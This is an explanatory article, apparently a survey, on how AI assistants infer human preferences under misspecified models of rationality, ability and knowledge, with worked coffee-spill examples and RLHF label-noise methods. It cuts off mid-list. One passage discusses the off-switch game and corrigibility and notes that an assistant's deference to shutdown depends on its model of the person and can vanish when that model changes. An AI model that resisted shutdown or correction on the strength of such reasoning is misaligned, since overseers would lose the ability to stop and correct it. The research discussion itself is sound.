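# Which way to err when an AI assistant is unsure about the person it serves

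## The assistant's model of a person

An AI assistant, whether a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, a coding tool or a chatbot, cannot directly observe what a person wants, so it has to estimate this from what the person does, chooses or says. Its designers also have to settle how much it should leave for the person to decide. Both tasks depend on a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's wishes, knowledge and abilities produce their behaviour. No human model is exact, so designers need to know which errors do less damage, and in particular whether an assistant should err towards overestimating or underestimating the person.

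### One spill, several explanations

Suppose a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and some of the coffee spills. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) uses a similar case to introduce a problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot has to work out whether the person tilted the cup on purpose or was unable to keep it upright. If it wrongly concludes that the spill was intended, it will spill coffee again when it carries the next cup by itself. A third possibility is that the person could have kept the cup level, and would have done so had they known it was full.

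The spill is good evidence of a wish to spill only if the person is rational, able and informed. *Rationality* here means reliably picking the better available option, judged by what the person believes. Someone whose thumb slips now and then is slightly less than fully rational in this sense. *Ability* determines which options are available. *Knowledge* is what the person believes about those options and their outcomes. The three failings can be roughly distinguished by their remedies. Someone who slipped will usually get it right on the next attempt, someone who is unable needs a better joystick, and someone who is uninformed needs to be told that the cup is full.

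Researchers sometimes explain the same kind of mistake differently. Jonnavittula and Losey treat an inexperienced operator as someone who can produce only certain movements, so the problem is one of ability. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, would instead look for a mistaken belief about how the machine responds to its controls, because people often act sensibly on wrong beliefs about the world, as when a driver skids on an icy road. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. Freedman and colleagues treat the cheaper packet as an option the shopper couldn't choose, but it is just as natural to say the shopper didn't know about it. Either way, the assistant's model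 of the person has to allow for the oversight, or the assistant will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

### From behaviour to wishes

The standard way to write down a person's wishes is as a *reward function*, r, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes better. *Reward inference* means working out r from behaviour. The usual tool is Bayes' rule. If c is what the person did, then

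P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The last term is the prior, the probability the assistant gave to r before observing anything. The middle term is the probability that a person with reward function r would do c, which the assistant gets from its human model. Two assistants with the same prior can watch the same spill and reach opposite conclusions if they assign different values to that middle term.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that many kinds of behaviour fit this scheme once an assistant treats them as choices from a set of options, the *choice set*. Some of these choices were never meant as messages. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so they must have thought its planned action was worse than stopping. If the shoes by the door are in a neat row, someone lined them up, which is evidence that somebody cares about tidiness.

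To get a probability for each choice, most work in the field assumes that people are *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational. For a choice set C,

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Better options are exponentially more likely, and the *rationality level* β controls how much more. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β goes to infinity they always pick the best option.

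Suppose that the person at the joystick wants the coffee to stay in the cup. Holding the cup level is worth 1 to them and tilting it is worth 0. The formula then gives a probability of exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1) for holding it level:

| Rationality level | Chance of holding the cup level | Chance of tilting it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 27% |
| β = 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The chance of choosing the better option depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. If the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the person with β = 5 chooses correctly just 62% of the time. Noisily rational people therefore make most of their mistakes where mistakes lose them little reward, and a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

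An assistant does the same calculation in reverse, inferring the reward function from the person's behaviour. Suppose it considers only two reward functions, the one above and its mirror image, in which tilting is worth 1 and holding level is worth 0, and gives them even odds. If its human model has β = 5, a single spill raises the probability that the person wanted to spill to 99.3%. With β = 1 the probability rises to 73%, and it would take three spills in a row to reach 95%. With β = 0 it stays at 50%, because random behaviour gives no evidence of what the person wants.

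Even with β still at 5, assumptions about the person's ability or knowledge can cancel the evidence as completely as an assumption of pure randomness. If the human model assumes that the person cannot hold the cup level, tilting is the only member of the choice set, so both reward functions predict it with certainty and the odds stay even. If the model assumes that the person thought the cup was empty, both movements would have looked equally good to them whatever they wanted, and the odds again stay even.

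The formula represents rationality as β and ability as the choice set, but it has no term for knowledge. It uses the actual value of each option, so it describes a person who may choose erratically but who appraises every option correctly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate those values perfectly. That is a strange assumption to make about somebody with β near zero. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) avoids this assumption by computing each option's value from the person's own beliefs, so a walk to a noodle shop that turns out to be closed can still count as evidence that the person likes noodles. *More Than Irrational* (2025) similarly explains apparently irrational behaviour by imperfect memory.

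Researchers keep the formula partly because it is convenient, but Jeon and colleagues also offer a derivation. If all we assume about a person is that they get, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the least committal probability distribution (the one with maximum entropy) is the noisily rational one. A wider margin means a lower β. But people often err in a consistent direction. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An assistant that treats such errors as noise will eventually conclude from the repeated smoking that the person wants to smoke. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noise cannot account for the full range of human failings. Researchers still adjust β, including when they train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).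 A recent example is *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

From here on, β always means reliability, and a higher value means a more reliable person. Other papers use different notation. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in a footnote to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that some authors write α for β and some write 1/β. Evans and colleagues use α on the same scale, so only the letter differs. But *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses β for noise, so β = 0 is a perfectly rational person and β = ∞ a random one. A person with β = 5 in that paper has β = 0.2 on the scale above, and would hold the cup level 55% of the time, not 99.3%.

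### Acting on an imperfect model

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the human model and how the person really behaves. An assistant's model is misspecified if it assumes β = 5 when the person's true level is 1, or assumes the shopper saw both packets of peanuts when the shopper did not. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) argues that there is no prospect of removing the mismatch entirely, because decades of cognitive science and behavioural economics have not produced an accurate model of human choice.

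How much harm the mismatch does depends on what the assistant does next. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts inference and action into one framework, now usually called an *assistance game*. The person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what determines it. In one example, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the assistant. To maximize expected value, the assistant should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each if it is in between.

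Assistance games have become much larger since then. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The game had more than 10^400 possible houses, while most earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. In one episode, the assistant builds the walls too tall, the person breaks a single block, and the assistant removes the rest of the extra height. Training the assistant required a model that predicts what people will do. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several, because an assistant that misreads how people communicate may do badly with real people.

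The usual measure of the damage is *regret*, the difference in value between the best available decision and the one the assistant made. Suppose the true θ is 0.3, so this person prefers staples, but the assistant misreads them and makes 90 paperclips. The payoff is 27. Ninety staples would have yielded 63, so the regret is 36. If the assistant had hedged and made 50 of each, the payoff would have been 50 and the regret 13. Ghosal and colleagues measure regret this way, against the true reward. Freedman and colleagues instead compare the assistant's decision with the one it would have made with the same evidence and a correct human model. Their version of regret can be negative, since a wrong model sometimes leads to a better action by luck.

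The assistant might also ask which item to make. *Deference* means leaving a decision to the person when the assistant could act on its own estimate. In *The Off-Switch Game*, which models whether a robot should let a person turn it off, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the incentive to defer to the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants and its assumption that the person is effective at choosing it. Their counterexample is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, however sincere the toddler's wishes. This kind of deference therefore depends on the assistant's model of the person and can disappear when that model changes.

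*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. In the paper's working example, the system should stop when someone presses a shutdown button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Later papers narrow the idea. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls goals corrigible if they allow changes requested through designated channels. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) considers only shutdown, and chiefly cases where carrying on would lead to catastrophe, because resisting shutdown need not be a fault in every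 setting.

Suppose the person at the joystick hits the stop button while the arm is carrying the cup well. A merely deferential assistant stops if its model of the person implies that they probably have a good reason, while a corrigible one stops even if the model implies that they have made a mistake.

### Too high or too low

An assistant can misjudge each of the three qualities in either direction. In the coffee case the errors look like this:

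| Quality | Overestimating the person | Underestimating the person |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | β too high: a slip of the thumb passes for a choice | β too low: a deliberate movement passes for a slip |
| Ability | The choice set includes a level cup, which this person cannot manage | The choice set leaves out a level cup, which this person could manage |
| Knowledge | The person supposedly knew that the cup was full, but had no idea | The person supposedly had no idea, but knew perfectly well |

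An assistant may credit someone with options they lack and also overlook options they have. Freedman and colleagues put such overlapping choice sets in a separate class. Similarly, an assistant can be wrong about a person's beliefs without overrating or underrating their knowledge. For example, the person may think the arm is slower than it is, while the assistant assumes they think it is faster than it is.

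An assistant that overestimates a person's ability can also underestimate their rationality. Suppose an operator wants to keep the cup level but can't do so with the joystick, and the assistant's model includes this goal but not the joystick's limits. Every run ends in a spill. The formula can fit this record only by lowering β to zero, so the assistant will conclude that the operator acts at random, even though they always choose the best option they have.

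### Two meanings of "conservative"

Writers on the subject describe assistants as conservative in two senses. Jonnavittula and Losey use the word of inference. A conservative robot, for them, draws weak conclusions from what it sees, and stays more uncertain about the person's wishes than it would if it knew what the person was really able to do. This is *cautious inference*. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use it of action. Their agent plans for the worst case among the theories of the world that it finds plausible, which makes it avoid anything new, and it hands the choice to a mentor, who may be a human, when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better. That second habit is deference. (Their β is a third thing again, a measure of pessimism between 0 and 1.)

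An assistant can be cautious in its inferences without deferring to the person, and it can defer without being cautious in its inferences. In the office supplies example, an assistant that sees the person make two paperclips, concludes little from it and makes 50 of each item has inferred cautiously but consulted nobody. Another might be nearly certain that the person wants paperclips and still wait for a yes before making any. A lower opinion of the person may well make an assistant more cautious in its inferences but less deferential.

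## Misjudging how rational a person is

An assistant that learns from people will rarely assume the right rationality level for them. Let β be the person's true level and β̂ the level the assistant assumes. Ghosal and colleagues studied the effects of overestimating and underestimating β, and recommend that designers who cannot measure it err on the low side. They support this with three short proofs, simulations and a small study with real people.

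### Three propositions

In Proposition 1, Ghosal and colleagues consider a person who always takes the best option. They state that this person's true reward function is a *maximum-likelihood estimate* at every β̂, meaning that no other reward function gives the observed choice a higher probability. Underestimating this person's rationality would then do no harm to an assistant that relies only on the likelihood.

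Ghosal and colleagues' proof has a gap. They keep the numerator of the noisily rational formula, exp(β̂ × r(c)), but drop the sum in the denominator. That sum also changes with the reward function, so the assistant can't ignore it when comparing reward functions.

A counterexample to the proposition is easy to find. In the simulations, a reward function assigns a value to each of four tile colours, and the squares of the four values add to 1. Suppose red is worth 1 to the person and the other colours are worth 0, and the person picks a red tile over a blue one. At β̂ = 1, the true reward function gives this choice a probability of 73%. A rival reward function in which red is worth 0.71 and blue −0.71 gives it 80%, because the difference between the two values is larger. The rival fits this choice better at every β̂ above zero. An assistant that adopted it would make detours to avoid blue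 tiles, even though the person doesn't mind them.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if nothing limits the size of the rewards, a single choice gives no maximum-likelihood estimate of them. When the chosen option has the highest reward, each doubling of all the rewards makes that choice more likely, and its probability keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it.

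Proposition 1 needs an assumption about the candidate reward functions. It is enough that every candidate assigns the same collection of values to the options, in a different order. The bottom of the fraction is then the same for all of them, and the top is largest for the candidates that put the highest value on what the person chose. A perfectly rational person's true reward function is always one of these. The two candidates in the coffee example meet the condition, since each gives one movement 1 and the other 0, but most realistic sets of candidates don't.

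Proposition 2 is that the assistant becomes more confident as β̂ rises. Ghosal and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the assistant's beliefs, which is highest when it considers all reward functions equally likely. At β̂ = 0, even odds stay even, as with the spilled coffee. As β̂ goes to infinity, the assistant rules out every reward function under which the person's choice was not the best one available. The proof covers only these two extremes, and confidence need not climb steadily between them, so the proposition is better read as a tendency. Suppose two reward functions both favour the person's choice, one by a margin of 10 and the other by 0.1. Starting from even odds, an assistant with β̂ = 1 gives the first a probability of 66%. With a very high β̂, the odds are even again, because an infallible person would make the same choice under either reward function.

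By Proposition 3, if the person picks an option that is worse than the best by an amount d, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−β̂ × d) under the true reward function. For d = 1, this limit is 37% at β̂ = 1 and 0.7% at β̂ = 5. An assistant that uses β̂ = 5 can therefore hardly explain the choice as a mistake, and its only other explanation is that the person wants something else.

This is a good reason to worry about overestimating how rational people are. But all three propositions are about what the assistant believes, and a mistaken belief does no harm until it changes what the assistant does.

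### Acting or waiting

Suppose a person wants either A or B, and the assistant starts with even odds. Each choice the person makes for A multiplies the odds on A by exp(β̂), and each choice for B divides them by the same factor, so the odds depend only on how many more times the person has chosen one than the other. The assistant can act on its best guess, which gains 1 if right and loses 4 if wrong, or wait, which gains 0. Acting is better than waiting on average only if the guess has more than an 80% chance of being right.

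If the true β is 1 and A is one choice ahead, the person wants A with probability 73%, and acting has an expected value of 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 4, or about −0.35. An assistant that uses the correct β will wait. An assistant with β̂ = 5 assigns A a probability of 99.3%, so it calculates an expected gain of 0.97 and acts.

The assistant could also err by the same factor in the other direction, with β̂ = 0.2. If A is five choices ahead, the probability that the person wants A is 99.3%, and acting is worth 0.97. This assistant is only 73% sure, so it waits and forgoes the 0.97. That loss is nearly three times as large as the loss from the other error.

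| Lead of A over B | True value of acting | β̂ = 0.2 | β̂ = 1 (correct) | β̂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.35 | waits | waits | acts |
| 2 | +0.40 | waits | acts | acts |
| 5 | +0.97 | waits | acts | acts |
| 7 | +0.995 | acts | acts | acts |

Which error is worse therefore depends largely on whether the assistant can keep watching the person choose. Suppose it acts as soon as acting looks better than waiting. If it overestimates the person's rationality, with β̂ = 5, it acts on the first choice it sees and loses 0.35 on average. With the correct value, it acts once either option is two ahead, which takes a little over three choices on average, and gains 0.40. With β̂ = 0.2, it waits for a lead of seven, which takes about 15 choices, and gains 0.995. If watching is free, the assistant that underestimates the person does best, but only because the one with the correct value acts too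 soon. An assistant that had the correct value and planned ahead would also keep watching. If each choice takes up the person's time, the larger gain may well not justify a dozen extra choices.

In another version of the example, a wrong guess loses 1 instead of 4, and the assistant cannot wait. It then chooses whichever option looks better, which is the same option for every β̂ above zero, so overestimating or underestimating the person's rationality does no harm.

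### Simulated people and real ones

With more than two candidate reward functions, β̂ can matter even when the assistant has to act. If β̂ is high, a correct choice barely helps the assistant distinguish between two reward functions that both predict it, but the assistant treats a single mistake as strong evidence against the true one. Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect in a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner and 1,000 candidate reward functions. A simulated, noisily rational person gave feedback by steering across the grid (a demonstration), picking the better of two paths (a comparison), or choosing where to halt the robot after seeing its planned path (an emergency stop).

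After five pieces of feedback, the assistant did whatever was best under the average of the reward functions it still considered possible. One version always assumed β̂ = 1, another was given the true β, and a third estimated β beforehand from 20 pieces of feedback on reward functions it already knew. Ghosal and colleagues scaled regret so that 0 means doing as well as an assistant that knows the person's wishes and 1 means doing no better than chance.

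When the simulated person was very erratic, β̂ = 1 was a large overestimate, and the assistant fixed at that value did much worse than the one that had estimated β. The assistant that had estimated β did nearly as well as the one that had been told it. When the person was more reliable than β̂ = 1 implies, all three had similar regret. This is the main evidence for erring on the low side. Underestimating the person did increase the mean squared error of the inferred colour values, but the assistant still chose good paths despite getting the size of the rewards wrong. Such errors are harmless in a grid, but they might not be if someone used the same numbers to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

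Jeon and colleagues had run a narrower test of the same question. When a person can either correct a robot or switch it off, their choice between the two is informative, and a separate rationality level describes how well they make it. Jeon and colleagues had the assistant assume levels from 0 to 10 when the true level was 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5. The harmful mistake was reading meaning into a choice the person made at random. If the person chose with even moderate care, getting the level wrong did little harm. The correct level didn't always give the lowest regret, but their measure of regret averages over everything the assistant still believes possible, which favours a confident assistant as long as the person is usually right.

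Ghosal and colleagues also simulated biased people: some who neglect the future, some who notice only the most intense moments of an experience, and some who are too optimistic or pessimistic about what will happen. The assistant didn't know about these biases and could only adjust β̂. Estimating β̂ reduced regret for the first two kinds of people. For people with both of those biases, regret was 0.37 at β̂ = 1, 0.11 with an estimated β̂, and 0.05 for an assistant that knew the exact biases. For demonstrations by people who neglect the future, lowering β̂ from the default of 1 to 0.5 brought the assistant's performance closer to that of the better-informed assistants, and raising it to 5 made performance worse.

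Adjusting β̂ didn't help with optimism or pessimism. When the bias is strong enough, every candidate reward function explains the person's behaviour about equally well, so no value of β̂ can identify the right one. A low β̂ gives some protection against errors the assistant doesn't understand, but less than understanding them would. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports heavy losses from treating biased people as merely noisy.

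In the human study, Ghosal and colleagues told seven participants what each colour was worth and asked them for 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. To make the demonstrations hard, they ran the game at six steps a second, and a participant who pressed no key in time kept moving in the same direction. Participants could take as long as they liked over the comparisons and saw both paths drawn on the screen. The assistant estimated β̂ from four reward functions and then tried to infer the fifth.

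Estimating β̂ worked better than the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where participants were close to perfect. The default presumably underestimated their rationality there, but this seems to have done them little harm. That fits the simulations, although seven people are too few to rule out a modest loss. The study also relied on a calibration period in which it told people what to want. An assistant in someone's kitchen has no such period, so its designers may have to guess.

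### When the assumed level makes no difference

In a model by Milli and colleagues, a noisily rational person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot estimates the person's reward function before deciding what to do. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its known features, and the weights can take any value. Theorem 5 states that a robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate will take the same actions whatever rationality level it assumes, so misjudging that level would seem not to matter.

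Because β always appears multiplied by the reward, the data determine only their product, and the assistant estimates the rewards by dividing that product by its assumed value, β̂. If the true β is 1, assuming 0.2 makes every estimated reward five times too large, and assuming 5 makes every one five times too small. Neither error changes which action has the highest estimated reward.

The second half of the theorem is that this does not hold for a Bayesian robot, which starts from a prior and acts on its average estimate. Because the prior has a fixed scale, the person's orders soon outweigh it if β̂ is high but barely change the estimate if β̂ is low. Two robots with different values of β̂ can therefore act differently.

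The theorem doesn't contradict the simulations, because Ghosal and colleagues used Bayesian assistants and fixed the overall size of the rewards. Their assistants couldn't compensate for an error in β̂ by making all the rewards five times larger, so the error instead affected the relative values they assigned to the colours or their confidence.

The theorem also does not show that a maximum-likelihood assistant acts well. Milli and colleagues call a robot robust if it acts as it would have acted with the correct β, even if that action is wrong. In the act-or-wait example, a maximum-likelihood assistant picks the likelier of the two reward functions and treats it as settled. When A is one choice ahead, it acts and loses 0.35 on average, at every β̂ above zero. Errors about the person's reliability don't affect it because it never takes that reliability into account. Milli and colleagues suggest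 that Theorem 5 may explain why a popular method that fixes β at 1 works well in practice. That is plausible for tasks where the assistant only has to rank its options, but the theorem gives no reason to expect good results where the assistant must also decide whether it knows enough to act.

Even without a prior, the scale of the rewards matters if the assistant has to compare them with something outside the model. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers a planner who learns several agents' costs from their choices. The planner first estimates β times the costs, then divides by β̂, an estimate of each agent's β. The relative error is the gap between β̂ and β divided by β̂. If β is 1, assuming 5 makes the estimated costs 80% too low, while assuming 0.2 makes them 400% too high. A planner who underrates an agent's reliability will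 therefore exaggerate how much that agent cares, whereas the same mistake made the Bayesian assistant more cautious.

### Choosing what to ask

So far the assistant has learned from whatever evidence it received. An assistant that can ask questions uses β̂ twice, first to predict which question will be most informative and then to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating a person's rationality can do real damage when the assistant is choosing a question.

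The best kind of question depends on how reliable the person is. Demonstrations are the most informative for reliable people, because the person picks one path out of all possible paths. But many of those paths would reveal little about what the person wants, and an erratic person will often take one of them. A comparison lets the assistant offer two revealing options and leave out the rest. At low rationality levels, comparisons are therefore more informative, even if the person is equally reliable at both tasks.

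In the main test, the simulated person had β = 10 for comparisons, 1 for emergency stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. An assistant that assumed 1 throughout therefore set β̂ ten times too low for comparisons and ten times too high for demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues then corrected β̂ for one step at a time and found that the right values were particularly important when the assistant was choosing the question. Once it had asked for a comparison, treating a reliable answer as a shaky one did relatively little harm. Because the assistant also overestimated β for demonstrations, the test doesn't isolate the effect of underestimation.

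They also tested the reverse case, with an assistant that assumed a value of 10 for every type of feedback when the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. This assistant correctly asked mostly for demonstrations, but then trusted them far too much. Correcting β̂ when interpreting feedback now made a larger difference than correcting it when choosing what to ask for. With the seven human participants, too, the benefit of estimating β̂ was clearest when the assistant could choose its questions (p = 0.0001).

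A designer who follows the advice to guess low might therefore want to use a low β̂ only when interpreting answers. If the assistant also uses it to decide what to ask, it will tend to ask for a choice between two options from people who could have shown it far more by demonstrating the task.

Recent systems have more such values to get wrong. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, with a separate formula for each. The formulas for demonstrations and comparisons contain a β, and the one for stops has a parameter for how unforgiving the person is as the robot's mistakes add up. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature of each question its own rationality level. Setting a level to zero assumes the person ignored that feature when answering, so the robot learns nothing about it. If the person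 did pay attention to it, the robot discards good evidence.

### People who rate chatbots' answers

Developers of language models face the same problem with their annotators, the people who compare pairs of answers to show which is better. If an annotator labels a pair correctly 90% of the time, halving β lowers this to 75%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes a method that, in a simulated grid, coped with labels slightly noisier than usual but did worse when β was half its usual value. Some of that loss would have occurred even if the method had accounted for the extra noise, since noisier labels contain less information.

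Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). They commonly describe noise by a *flip rate* ε, the chance that a label is reversed. This is a cruder assumption than a low β, because a noisily rational annotator errs mostly on close calls, while a flip is equally likely whether the two answers are nearly equal or one is brilliant and the other terrible.

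What a developer does with an estimate of ε can matter more than the estimate itself. According to *PORT* (2026), a variant called conservative DPO reduces the influence of labels that might be flipped. The more noise the developer assumes, the less the model learns from each label, which is how a low β̂ works in a Bayesian assistant. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, does something quite different. If L is the ordinary loss for a label and L′ is the loss with the label reversed, it uses

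((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε)

The method subtracts the estimated contribution of the flipped labels and scales up what remains. If the assumed noise rate ε is right, the average loss equals the average loss with clean labels. But the scaling makes each update larger as ε grows. When the model does not yet prefer either answer in a pair, the update is 1.25 times the ordinary size at ε = 0.1 and five times at ε = 0.4.

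Suppose the annotators get one label in ten wrong, a flip rate of 10%. If the developer assumes perfect labels, the model learns over many similar comparisons to be 90% sure of the better answer, which is slightly less sure than it should be. If the developer instead assumes a flip rate of 40%, training adds a constant push towards the better answer, however sure the model already is, so in this method underestimating people leads to extreme conclusions. The ordinary loss, which assumes perfect labels, can also lead a model with enough capacity to memorize individual wrong labels. The *Guide* puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%, where the update is at most 1.67 times the ordinary size, so a modest misjudgement within that range is unlikely to be disastrous.

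Lowering β̂ for every comparison may also achieve nothing. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes an experiment on questions that tend to provoke known errors of judgement, in which three out of four training labels favoured the biased answer. Accuracy collapsed in all the models trained with a fixed β̂ of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. On the larger of two sets of questions, it fell from 42.4% before training to about 1.7%. A uniform discount weakens the good labels along with the bad ones, so the model still learns the biased answers that most labels favour.

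Setting β̂ separately for each comparison did work. A second language model estimated the probability that the annotator's choice reflected a bias, and a higher probability meant a lower β̂ for that label. The trained model then reached 67.6% accuracy. The gain depended heavily on how well the second model could detect the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β̂ baseline on the 21 types of bias it detected at least 85% of the time, but barely changed on the four where it did little better than guessing. The labels were artificial, and every question had a known right answer. Letting a model decide which human judgements to discount risks paternalism, as the paper notes, and that risk is surely greater where no right answer exists.

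Other recent methods also judge labels one by one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison by the estimated probability that its label reports the true preference. If these weights could vary freely, the data alone could not determine what people want, so the method assumes that most labels are accurate and penalizes departures from that assumption. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair's label is correct, flipped or a tie. In a test on a small model, it outperformed the rival methods with 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels deliberately swapped, using the same settings throughout. This is encouraging for developers who don't know how many of their labels are flipped, although random swaps are much easier to handle than a bias that labelers share.

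Another approach is to estimate how reliable each annotator is. This faces the same difficulty as Theorem 5, because β and the size of the rewards appear only as a product. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) avoid this problem by fixing part of the formula for rationality in advance. They applied their method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and found that estimated rationality varied with age, location and familiarity with language models. But the method fits a single reward function to everybody, so a group with unusual tastes would disagree with that function more often and could be mistaken for a less rational one.

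Annotators can also look unreliable because they were given harder questions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true preferences and the annotators' accuracy together, so that someone who happened to get many ambiguous pairs doesn't get a poor score for it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether there is always a preference to recover. People asked about an unfamiliar or value-laden matter often answer without having an opinion, and β̂ should be zero for such answers. Others form a preference as they answer. Someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and an assistant that attributes all the variation to carelessness will misread them. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent annotators err more in one direction than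 the other. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who excludes annotators as unreliable therefore also has considerable influence over what the model learns to treat as harmful.

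## Misjudging what a person is able to do

A person's choice is evidence of what they want only when compared with the other options they had. If an assistant is wrong about those options, it can conclude that the person didn't want to do something when they were unable to do it.

Suppose the person steering Jonnavittula and Losey's robot arm wants the coffee to stay in the cup, but can't help spilling at least three quarters of it. They spill three quarters, when the only other thing they could have done was spill it all. The assistant considers two reward functions and gives them even odds. One is the share of the coffee that stays in the cup, and the other is the share that spills. With β = 5, its conclusion depends on which spills it thinks were possible:

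| Spills the assistant thinks were possible | Probability that the person wants the coffee in the cup |
|---|---|
| Three quarters or all (correct) | 78% |
| None, a quarter, half, three quarters or all | 8% |
| Three quarters only | 50% |

The assistant in the second row thinks the person turned down three better ways to keep the coffee in the cup, so it concludes that they probably wanted to spill it.

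### Too many options or too few

Jonnavittula and Losey argue that robots will inevitably misjudge a person's choice set, meaning the options the person is able to choose from, and should err towards making it too small. Their proofs assume that the person always picks the best option they have, that no two options are equally good, and that the assumed choice set includes what the person did. The robot can then rule out every reward function that favours another option in the assumed set.

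Each extra option the assistant thinks the person has gives it another chance to rule something out. By Proposition 1, an assistant that overestimates the person's ability becomes more confident than one that knows the true choice set, while one that underestimates that ability stays less confident.

Propositions 2 and 3 describe the worst cases. If the assistant overestimates the person, the set of options it assumes the person had may include one the person would have preferred but could not do. The assistant then rules out the true reward function and can become certain of a wrong one. If it underestimates the person, the set may contain only what the person did, and the assistant then learns nothing.

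The same assumptions give a stronger guarantee than Jonnavittula and Losey state. The best option in the person's real choice set is also the best in any smaller set that contains that option. An assistant that underestimates what the person can do therefore never rules out the true reward function or assigns it a lower probability than it did at the start.

The guarantee no longer holds if the person sometimes slips. Suppose a person who could spill none, half or all of their coffee wants to keep it in the cup, but slips and spills half. With β = 5, an assistant that knows all three options still considers it equally likely that the person wanted to spill the coffee or keep it. An assistant that overlooks the option of spilling everything becomes 92% sure that the person wanted to spill it, while one that overlooks the option of spilling nothing becomes 92% sure that they wanted to keep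 it. Neither of these two assistants is cautious, although both underestimate the person by one option.

Proposition 1 also needs a flat prior, which Jonnavittula and Losey do not list among their assumptions. Suppose an assistant assigns three reward functions prior probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. If it knew the person's true choice set, it would rule out the first function after seeing the person's action and give the other two 50% each. If it underestimates what the person can do, it may rule out nothing and remain 90% sure of the first.

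Learning nothing is therefore only as safe as the assistant's initial beliefs. It does little harm if the assistant starts out undecided and asks before acting. But if the manufacturer set up the arm to expect everyone to want the same thing, people with unusual wishes can't correct it.

The remaining assumption is that the set includes what the person did. Jonnavittula and Losey point out that the robot can satisfy this simply by adding the action once it has seen it. But if a person does something the assistant thought impossible, the assistant is probably wrong about other options too. Freedman and colleagues would instead have it fall back on a safe default behaviour.

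### Comparing people with clumsier versions of themselves

An assistant could wait for the person to demonstrate everything they are able to do, but this would take far too long. People who are trying to do a task well rarely show their worst. For a noisily rational person with n options, on a scale where the worst is worth 0 and the best 1, Proposition 4 puts the chance of seeing the worst option at least once in N demonstrations at no more than

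1 − [(n − 2 + exp(β)) / (n − 1 + exp(β))]^N

With two options and β = 5, that is 29% after 50 demonstrations.

Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm instead invents alternatives by altering what the person did. It produces three kinds:

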